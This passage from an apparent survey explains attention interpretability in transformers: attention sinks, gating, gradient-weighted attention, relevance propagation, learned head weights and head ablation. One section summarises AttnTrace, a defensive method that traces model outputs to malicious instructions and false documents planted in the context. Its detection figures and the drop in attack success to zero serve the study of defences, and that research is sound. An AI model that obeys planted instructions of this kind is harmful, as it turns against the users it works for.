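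In large language models, the usual sink is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" after trying to run models on endless text with a fixed amount of memory. When they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158. (A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

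A token can therefore be necessary even if its vector contributes almost nothing. If a sink has a weight of 0.8, the other tokens share 0.2. Without the sink, their weights must sum to 1, so each becomes five times as large, and a head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a long vector. Serrano and Smith's erasure test rescales the remaining weights in the same way, so it could show a large effect for a sink even if the sink's value were exactly zero.

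### A harmless place for unused attention

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to softmax. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Even if nothing in the text matches the query, the head still outputs a weighted average of the values. A position with a high score and a near-zero value keeps that output small. The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it.

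If a sink has score b and a value of zero, the other tokens keep this share of the weight:

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The exponentials of the three tokens' scores of 2, 1 and 0 sum to 11.1. Adding a sink with a score of 5, whose exponential is 148.4, leaves the three tokens with 7 percent of the weight, in the same proportions as before. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context? (2026)* proves that adding a sink with a learned score is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 when the text contains a strong match for the query and close to 0 otherwise.

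Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the explanation by training small language models with altered attention. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight was above 0.3, and 18 percent of heads in their standard model met this threshold. When they gave every head an extra learned key whose value vector was zero, 73 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink and none used the first token. They then replaced the zero vector with fixed vectors of large length. With one such vector at its longest setting, 1.5 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink and 26 percent used the first token. Training evidently tends to produce sinks at positions whose values add little to the head's output.

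Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token removes the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, this change cut the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 percent, while the loss barely changed (3.07 with softmax, 3.10 without). In a smaller model, the sinks returned when the sigmoid weights were made to sum to 1. This is strong evidence that normalization is at least part of the cause.

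### When sinks form

In the standard small model by Gu and colleagues, attention sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a 20,000-step training run. They did not form when there was too little training data. They also do not depend on meaningful text, since 91 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on sequences of random tokens, compared with 99 percent on natural text.

Sinks also take a few layers to develop. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump around layer 2. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the internal vectors reorganize about two to three layers before a sink appears, and shows that altering those vectors can change the sinks in later layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found no sink heads at any point in training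 in the first two layers of three models with about a billion parameters each.

The jump in length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream, which carries them through most of the network until late blocks cancel them. Before each attention layer, normalization rescales the vector, which leaves every entry tiny except the few extreme ones. The heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first token whatever the text is, and can learn to give it a key that matches most queries.

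Massive activations help produce sinks but aren't required for them. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the activations by changing the normalization, the sinks remained.

### What sinks are for

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks prevent over-mixing, which happens when repeated blending, over enough layers or a long enough text, makes the vectors too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink add almost nothing, which slows the blending. If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. Among small models trained on the same total number of tokens, those trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 was 46 percent at 8 billion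 parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

Their more direct test is less convincing. They replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and the change spread much further through the vectors at other positions when they had removed the special token that starts every text. But removing that token can break a model, and a broken model might blend its vectors more for other reasons. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

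One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, which serves as a sink. Among the value vectors that Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the apostrophe's is the longest and the start token's is the shortest. The head therefore makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

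Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that some computations require them, using tasks where the model must act only after a trigger. Sun and colleagues think sinks bias some heads towards nearby words, and report that sinks can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. Both can be right if what a model needs is a way to switch a head off. Ordinary softmax attention offers little besides a sink for this, but other designs have alternatives.

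### Background patches and registers

Vision transformers have a similar problem. Some patches, often in plain background, have unusually long vectors and attract much of the attention, so heatmaps highlight empty areas. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. In three families of models trained with registers, patches no longer had these unusually long vectors.

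*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved a similar result without retraining. Its method identifies the small set of neurons that produce the large values, appends an extra token to the input, and activates those neurons there instead of at the patches, so the extreme vectors appear at the extra token. The modified models performed comparably to models trained with registers, and their attention maps became easier to interpret.

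A model with a cleaner attention map may still use sinks. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that registers mostly take over the role. They also found two kinds of sink that look identical in a heatmap. In the early and middle layers of a large vision model, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so heads that attended to them added little. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which the paper calls broadcasting.

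The length of the value is a sound test for the first kind. If a head gives a sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, no value is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink has an attention weight of 0.9, the other values have length at most 2, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value has length at most about 0.33. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer value.

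Fesser and colleagues confirmed this difference by replacing the sinks' values. Setting a value to zero changed the final vectors very little for sinks with short values, but considerably for broadcasting sinks. Yet replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from another picture had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. So in the heads they tested, even broadcasting sinks contributed mostly a constant, which reveals little about the particular picture.

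It is less clear whether this holds for language models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists a fixed bias among the proposed explanations of sinks. But *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both text and images, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

### Gated attention

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, giving each head a real one should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate:

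gated output = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's ordinary output, X is the vector at the position receiving the information, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1. The experiments compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
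| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 1053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the current position. We would expect this if heads use sinks to switch off for some queries but not others. Gating the values removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which again shows that the two are separable.

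The better perplexity doesn't prove that sinks were harmful, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step. Qiu and colleagues got much of the same gain, reaching a perplexity of 5.847, by normalizing each head's output without a gate. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, gated and ungated 1.7-billion-parameter models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in their training. After the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model scored 31.7.

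Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses such gates. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) instead include a learned sink score in each head's softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating comes from full softmax attention over at most 128,000 tokens, while newer models often use different designs and longer contexts.

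Gates can also change which kinds of sinks a model has. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision model with gates, the average number of sinks that switch a head off fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

A gate does not make the attention weights a better measure of contribution. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out that the weights still sum to 1 after gating. A gated head can put 0.9 of its weight on an informative noun while its gate is at 0.01. The noun then contributes almost nothing, even though the head's heatmap looks more meaningful than one with an attention sink.

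### Reading a heatmap that contains sinks

A column that stays dark for nearly every query, across unrelated inputs, is probably a sink. To find out what it contributes:

1. Multiply each weight by its value, then by the gate if there is one and by the output matrix, and compare the lengths of the results.
2. If the sink's contribution is still large, replace its value with its average over other inputs and run the rest of the network again.
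3. If the output hardly changes, treat the contribution as a constant. It can't explain why the model responded differently to this input than to others.

Many studies of BERT left out the special tokens. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from the remaining weights if attention to the special tokens matters when the model runs. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the rest is particularly misleading. In the example with a sink score of 5, the other three tokens share 7 percent of the weight, but rescaling would return their weights to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as if the head were fully active. A heatmap that omits a sink should therefore keep the other weights at their original size and state how much weight the sink received.

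## Do gradients or learned head weights make attention a better guide?

An attention weight isn't tied to any particular output. When an image classifier processes a photograph of a dog and a cat, it computes its attention weights once and then scores every class. A heatmap of those weights is therefore the same whether it is meant to explain the score for "dog" or "cat". Rollout has the same limitation, since it only multiplies those weights together.

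Many methods connect attention to one output by using the gradient of that output's score with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast the score would rise if the weight rose slightly. Suppose the three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The score for class A is the first entry of the head's output minus the second, and the score for class B is the second minus the first.

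| Token | Weight | Gradient for A | Weight × gradient for A | Weight × gradient for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| second | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| third | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first token supports A, the second supports B, and the third doesn't affect the choice between them. The products for A add up to its score of 0.43, but only because this score is linear in the weights. In a real network, later layers are nonlinear, so the products only estimate each token's contribution. Serrano and Smith had already found in 2019 that this product ranked items better than the weight alone.

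### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with rollout's multiplication across layers. For a chosen class, the method works as follows:

1. Start from the class score and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. Each attention weight receives a relevance, R.
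2. Compute ∇A, the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight.
3. In each layer, multiply R and ∇A entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. Add the identity matrix I for the residual connection.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across the layers, and read off the row for the CLS token, from which the model makes its prediction.

In symbols:

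- Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺
- map = Ā_L × Ā_(L−1) × … × Ā₁

They tested a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by masking pixels in order of relevance and recording the model's accuracy. The table gives, in percentages, the area under the accuracy curve as the share of masked pixels rises from 10 to 90 percent, and how well the maps matched the annotated outlines of objects in 4,276 images.

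| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without the gradient | 18.2 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues, complete | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 |

The gradient accounts for 1.2 points of the method's 3-point improvement over rollout in the first column and all of its improvement in the second. The gradient also made the maps class-specific. For pictures with two objects, the method produced a different map for each object, while most alternatives highlighted the same regions for both.

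Setting negative products to zero discards information. In the example, the map for A would show the second token, which counts against A, as no more relevant than the third, which has no effect. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead tries the complete signed gradient and its absolute value.

A few months later, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), the same team replaced R with the attention weights, so the method no longer needs the first step. They also added rules for models in which text attends to an image or a decoder attends to an encoder. The method may need further changes for models that control robots. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) notes that existing gradient-weighted methods assume a single pass through the attention layers, but some of these models make repeated passes.

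### Passing relevance through attention

The backward pass in the 2020 method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the contributions in every layer add up to the prediction score. If a linear layer computes 6 + 4 = 10 from two inputs, LRP assigns 60 percent of the relevance to the first and 40 percent to the second.

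Attention is harder to divide up because it multiplies a weight by a value, and the network computes both from its input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, gave each factor half. For one entry of a head's output with relevance R, and attention scores sⱼ:

- relevance of αⱼ = relevance of vⱼ = ½ × αⱼvⱼ / Σₖ αₖvₖ × R
- relevance of sⱼ = sⱼ × (relevance of αⱼ − αⱼ × total relevance of all the weights)

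The second formula passes relevance back through softmax, and a further equal split divides it between the query and the key. A token can therefore receive credit for affecting where the head attended as well as for supplying the information the head moved. Methods that hold the attention weights fixed, such as ALTI, miss a token's effect on where the head attends.

*AttnLRP* takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. In tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than existing methods. *Revisiting LRP* points out that such methods overlook the encoding of each token's position, so the relevance no longer adds up to the output.

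The equal split also means that scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2 × 3 × 4 to get 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. In either case, setting any input to zero would lower the output by 24. The paper also compares two small attention networks, without softmax, that multiplied their matrices in a different order but produced identical outputs. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

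### Attention in Shapley values and concept scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its players. Each player's share is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. To explain a prediction, we can treat the tokens as players and the model's output as the payoff, masking the tokens that are absent. This requires many runs of the model, even with approximations such as the widely used SHAP.

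In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) instead computed the payoff from gradient-weighted attention, which takes one forward and one backward pass. They tested several payoffs on BERT classifiers. The table shows how far the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over several cut-offs, when they masked the top-scoring tokens (a larger drop is better) and when they kept only those tokens (a smaller drop is better).

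| Score | SST-2, top masked | SST-2, only top kept | IMDb, top masked | IMDb, only top kept | AG News, top masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 |
| Attention from CLS | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from CLS | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 |

Gradient weighting closed most of the gap between raw attention and SHAP, and on IMDb it beat SHAP on one measure and lost on the other. The Shapley framework contributed nothing to this result, because the payoff in the third row is a plain sum over tokens. Each token adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added, so its Shapley value equals its gradient-weighted attention, up to scale. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this. A payoff based on attention between pairs of tokens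 did worse, scoring 0.166 on SST-2 and 0.125 on IMDb with the top tokens masked.

Eggen and colleagues also added attention to TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept, such as stripes, influences a class, such as zebra. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the internal vectors of striped images from those of other images, which gives a direction for "stripes". It then reports the share of zebra pictures in which moving the vectors in that direction would raise the zebra score. In deep layers, information about stripes has spread to patches that show none, so their version weights each patch's effect by the attention it receives from CLS.

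In a vision transformer, the most closely related concept usually scored highest in deep layers, but results for single images were inconsistent. In one photograph of a dalmatian, the visibly dotted regions supported the class, but in another they partly counted against it. Eggen and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to check either version against, so it is unclear whether attention made the scores more accurate.

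### How scores for attribution maps can mislead

Researchers judge attribution maps mainly by these tests:

- **Deletion and insertion:** remove the most relevant parts first and record how fast the model's confidence falls, or start from an empty input and restore the most relevant parts first.
- **Agreement with ablation:** correlate the scores with the measured effects of removing parts of the input.
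- **Agreement with people:** compare the highlighted parts with those that annotators marked.

The third test measures plausibility, or how closely the words a method picks out match the words people marked. Chefer and colleagues used it on film reviews, where their 2020 method matched people's choices more closely than the alternatives did.

Deletion tests and agreement with ablation both provide evidence about faithfulness, but they can rank methods differently. You et al. compared several methods on BERT. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out and its deletion score. The deletion score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. CP-LRP is an older form of relevance propagation that holds the attention weights fixed and passes all relevance through the values.

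| Ranking | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP had a slightly better deletion score. On IMDB, leave-one-out had less than half the deletion score of either LRP method, probably because long reviews often repeat their verdict, so the effect of removing one word is a poor predictor of the effect of removing many. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement with leave-one-out to its softmax rule, since switching the rule off helped most in the middle and later layers.

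The way a test removes information matters too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the model from attending to the patch. The table gives the area under the confidence curve during deletion, where lower is better.

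| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM (attention × gradient, averaged over layers) | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient rollout (attention × gradient, combined across layers) | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM (internal features × gradient) | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

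When black replaced the deleted patches, every method did about as well as deleting patches at random. The black and white values were outside the brightness range of the test scans, so the model's confidence could fall because the image looked unusual, regardless of which patches were missing. Attention masking showed clear differences between the methods. The best method also depended on how patches were removed. Gradient rollout scored best with black patches and Grad-CAM with white or dark ones, and the two tied under attention masking.

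Poolpol and colleagues then asked how much of the gradient methods' advantage came from being given the class to explain. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, and compared the averaged maps with maps from attention alone.

| Method | Deletion, one class (lower is better) | Deletion, averaged over classes | Insertion, one class (higher is better) | Insertion, averaged over classes |
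| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |

When no class was specified, gradient rollout did no better than raw attention. This supports the idea that gradients help mainly by connecting attention to an output, and do little to make it a better general measure of importance. For a specific class, Grad-CAM did as well as gradient rollout, though it doesn't use attention weights directly.

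The study tested one model, with an accuracy of only 0.57, on 116 scans, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The problem with black patches is probably more general. Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans even though their deletion scores differed considerably, so a radiologist could not have picked out the faithful ones by eye.

### What each method guarantees

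Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see. They sort attribution methods by five of these choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve when passing relevance backwards. The choices determine which formal properties a method has.

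| Method | Guarantee | What the scores still depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | The way of removing a part |
| Integrated gradients | The same, and the scores add up to the change from the reference | The reference and the path |
| Shapley values of the output | Scores add up, and interchangeable parts get equal scores | The meaning of "absent" |
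| Relevance propagation | Relevance adds up to the output, if every rule conserves it | The rules and the order of operations |
| Gradient-weighted attention | None of these | The chosen output and the treatment of negative products |

A formal guarantee doesn't make a method accurate in the sense a user may care about. Integrated gradients has two of these properties, yet its correlation with leave-one-out on BERT was about zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right for importance in general. But if a user wants to know what would happen without a particular passage, ablation can answer that question, and we can test how well attention predicts the answer.

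### Learning how much to trust each head

Plain averaging gives every head an equal say. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead measured how well each head's attention predicts the effects of ablation. Their method, AT2, scores a source (a token, sentence or passage in the prompt) by

score of source = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ

Here aₕ is head h's attention to the source's tokens while the model generates a sentence, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. Suppose head 1 gives passages A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Plain averaging ranks B first, with scores of 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B. If the coefficients are 2 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2, AT2 ranks A first, with scores of 1.21 for A and 0.27 for B.

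To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses.
2. For each prompt, run 32 ablations. In each one, ignore every token of the context with probability one half, by masking attention to it in all layers and heads.
3. Record how probable the original response remains.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with those probabilities (on a logit scale).

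Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but it only has to be done once per model. Explaining a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, or an eighth of a backward pass. The main alternative, an earlier method by the same researchers, fits a separate linear model to each response and needs at least 32 ablations for each one. AT2 therefore uses less compute overall after about 2,000 responses.

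"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tests AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. It also traces the final answers of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, back to the model's intermediate reasoning. The two measures are the fall in a response's log-probability after removing the five top-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations.

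AT2 beat plain averaging and gradients on both measures, and did about as well as fitting a new model with many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself. Removing passages with low AT2 scores from the prompt also improved answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages among many distractors.

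One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. In answering a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini listed goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attended to those three numbers in the article, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

These results are the best evidence so far that attention can substitute for ablation, but the test used the same kind of ablation as the training. AT2 also counts only direct attention from the response to a source. If a fact first moves from the source to another position and the response retrieves it there, the source gets credit only if direct attention to it happens to rise with its influence. And because the score is a sum, it can't represent cases where either of two passages would have been enough.

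*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions, using 1,152 heads as predictors. Its training data include only responses with correct final answers, so the learned weights may be less reliable for incorrect responses, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

### Tracing an answer to planted text

If someone plants malicious text in a model's context, the text responsible for the resulting output is known, so attribution methods can be tested against it independently. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used this test to study two weaknesses of plain averaging. A passage's attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the signal. And when several passages push the model towards the same answer, attention is divided among them. If m tokens have identical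 keys, softmax gives each a weight of at most 1/m.

AttnTrace averages the attention to only the five most attended tokens in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40 percent of the passages, and averages the results. This makes competing passages appear together less often. Wang and colleagues suspect that full stops collect information from their sentences. If so, full stops differ from the attention sinks at the start of a text, which contribute little.

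The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In MuSiQue, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into texts of about 11,000 words. In HotpotQA, they planted five false documents for each question. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | HotpotQA, precision | HotpotQA, seconds |
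| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| TracLLM (search using several kinds of ablation) | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

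Leave-one-out failed because the planted texts were redundant. Running the model with each passage alone avoids this problem, and on MuSiQue it performed nearly as well as AttnTrace in a fifth of the time. Attention's large advantage over leave-one-out therefore comes partly from choosing the wrong ablation. On HotpotQA, though, AttnTrace beat every form of ablation by a wide margin.

AT2 beat plain averaging on all three datasets with planted instructions but lost to it on all three with planted falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads differ between tasks. This conflicts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that the learned head weights transfer well, although they tested transfer only among ordinary questions and summaries. Anyone who uses these weights on a new kind of text should check them against fresh ablations.

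AttnTrace also works when the model's attention weights are unavailable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer questions whose context contained three planted instructions, then used the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B to look for the cause. They recovered 92 percent of the malicious passages. Removing the five top-scoring passages cut the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero, so those passages mattered to GPT-5's answers, but we can't tell from Llama's attention how GPT-5 processed them.

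## What do single attention heads do, and how can that be tested?

Researchers study single attention heads over many inputs to find out what a network does with its input tokens, which even a perfect ranking of those tokens wouldn't show. They look at where a head attends and what it copies from there, then remove or alter the head to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

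Elhage and colleagues made the split between a head's query-key and value-output operations exact by multiplying its matrices together in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at the position that receives information, and xⱼ the vector at a position that supplies it:

- score: sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d
- output: Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the head's queries, keys and values, and W_O is its output matrix. Softmax turns the attention scores into the weights αᵢⱼ. A heatmap displays only these weights, which depend on the query-key matrix, W_QᵀW_K, but not on the value-output matrix, W_O W_V.

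Suppose the three entries of a vector mark whether a word is a noun, feminine and plural, so the French word "maisons" (houses) is (1, 1, 1). Three heads each give the word a weight of 0.9. The first head's value-output matrix passes on only the second entry, the next head's only the third, and the last head's only the second with its sign reversed. The heads contribute (0, 0.9, 0), (0, 0, 0.9) and (0, −0.9, 0), but their heatmaps are identical.

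The separation also limits what one head can do. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key matrix relates "in" and "at" to "keep", and the value-output matrix relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head relates "in" to "mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in small models with one attention layer.

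With more layers, one head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values. If it feeds into the values, the two heads act like a single head whose attention matrix is the product of theirs, which is the case rollout describes. If it feeds into the queries or keys, the earlier head changes where the later one attends, and multiplying attention matrices does not capture this.

### How an induction head works

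An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. In a text of the form "A B … A", it attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", then when "Durs" appears a second time, the head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely to come next.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from the first "ley" to the "Durs" before it. It adds the information "the previous token was Durs" to the residual stream at "ley".
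2. The induction head computes its key at "ley" from that information.
3. At the second "Durs", the head's query matches keys at positions that follow a "Durs", so the head attends to "ley".
4. The head's value-output matrix raises the score of whichever token the head attends to, here "ley".

The induction head's heatmap correctly shows where the prediction came from. But it doesn't show that the head attended to "ley" because of the token before it, which may get almost no weight. Elhage and colleagues add that gradients can miss this token too. The rate at which a softmax weight changes with its own score is α(1 − α), which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.67 but only 0.0003 for a weight of 0.9997. When the head attends very sharply, the gradient reaching the key is therefore close to zero. (When no earlier match exists, the head attends to the first token, an attention sink.)

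### How to ablate or patch a head

An ablation of a head, or of a group of heads, usually goes like this:

1. Choose a set of inputs and a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers.
2. Run the model and record the measure.
3. Run it again, but replace the head's output with zeros or with its average over a reference dataset. Let the later layers compute as usual.
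4. Repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen heads, and compare the effects.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Replacing the output with its average instead keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between inputs.

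Activation patching swaps in information from another input:

1. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name.
2. Run the model on the second input and save the head's output.
3. Run the model on the first input, but insert the saved output in place of the head's own.
4. Measure how far the model's answer moves towards its answer to the second input.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which inserts the saved output only along chosen routes. For example, it can change what a head adds directly to the final scores while every other head still receives the head's original output.

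A researcher can also replace a head's attention pattern alone, which is the most direct test of a heatmap because only the attention weights change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this with training checkpoints of the Pythia language models. It applies a head's later attention pattern to the values that the same head computed earlier in training, then measures the change in the probability of the correct token. Many of the heads with the largest effects were attention sinks, so the researchers discarded any head whose weight on the first token had risen for every query.

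Ablations can mislead for practical reasons. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that ablation code inserted at the wrong point in a layer removes the wrong quantity. Accuracy is too coarse a measure of damage near its ceiling, and it can't show further damage once it reaches its floor. Even with suitable controls, an effect that looks specific to one task may not replicate.

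### Do induction heads produce in-context learning?

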